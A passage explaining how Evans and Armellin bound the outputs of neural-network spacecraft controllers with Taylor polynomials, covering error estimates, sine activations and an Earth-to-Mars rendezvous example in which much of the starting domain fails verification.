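The sizes of the terms decay exactly along the fitted curve, which gives an estimated error of 0.00001 after the fourth order. At d = 1, the omitted terms add up to 0.0000111, about 11% more, because the method counts only the first of infinitely many. An unexpectedly large higher-order term would cause a larger discrepancy. The stated bound also leaves out errors from rounding and from calculating the flight in steps.

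For the rendezvous, such errors are probably far too small to matter except in pieces that barely pass. A strict guarantee would require replacing the estimate with a proven limit on all the omitted terms.

The study relies mainly on weight analysis, but the analysis also affected the design. Evans and Armellin chose sine activations because a Taylor polynomial needs a smooth function, and the kink in a ReLU would have ruled out the method. Unlike a clip or a monotonic design, sine activations don't limit the outcome by themselves, but they make it possible to analyse the finished network.

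Evans and Armellin used random tests in their other example, a flight from Earth to Mars lasting about 1,114 days. The network has seven inputs and 17,347 adjustable numbers, and the limit applies to the spacecraft's speed relative to Mars when it comes within 577,000 km of the planet. To choose a reasonable limit, they calculated 10,000 optimal flights from random starting positions. The highest speed was 296.25 metres per second, and they added 10% to get a limit of about 326. Since the tests only helped to set the limit, a rare flight they missed can't invalidate the bounds.

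The domain was a box of starting positions that extended 125,000 km either way in two directions and 25,000 km in the third. The procedure divided it into 478 pieces, and a large part of the box failed. The planned starting point lies on the border of some failing pieces, so the slightest error in certain directions puts the spacecraft into one of them. The bound for a piece covers its worst point, which may be thousands of kilometres away, so a spacecraft that starts almost exactly as planned might still arrive slowly enough, but the analysis can't guarantee it. Evans and Armellin concluded that one could call the controller inadequate, and that engineers might have to retrain it and repeat the assessment until it passes.
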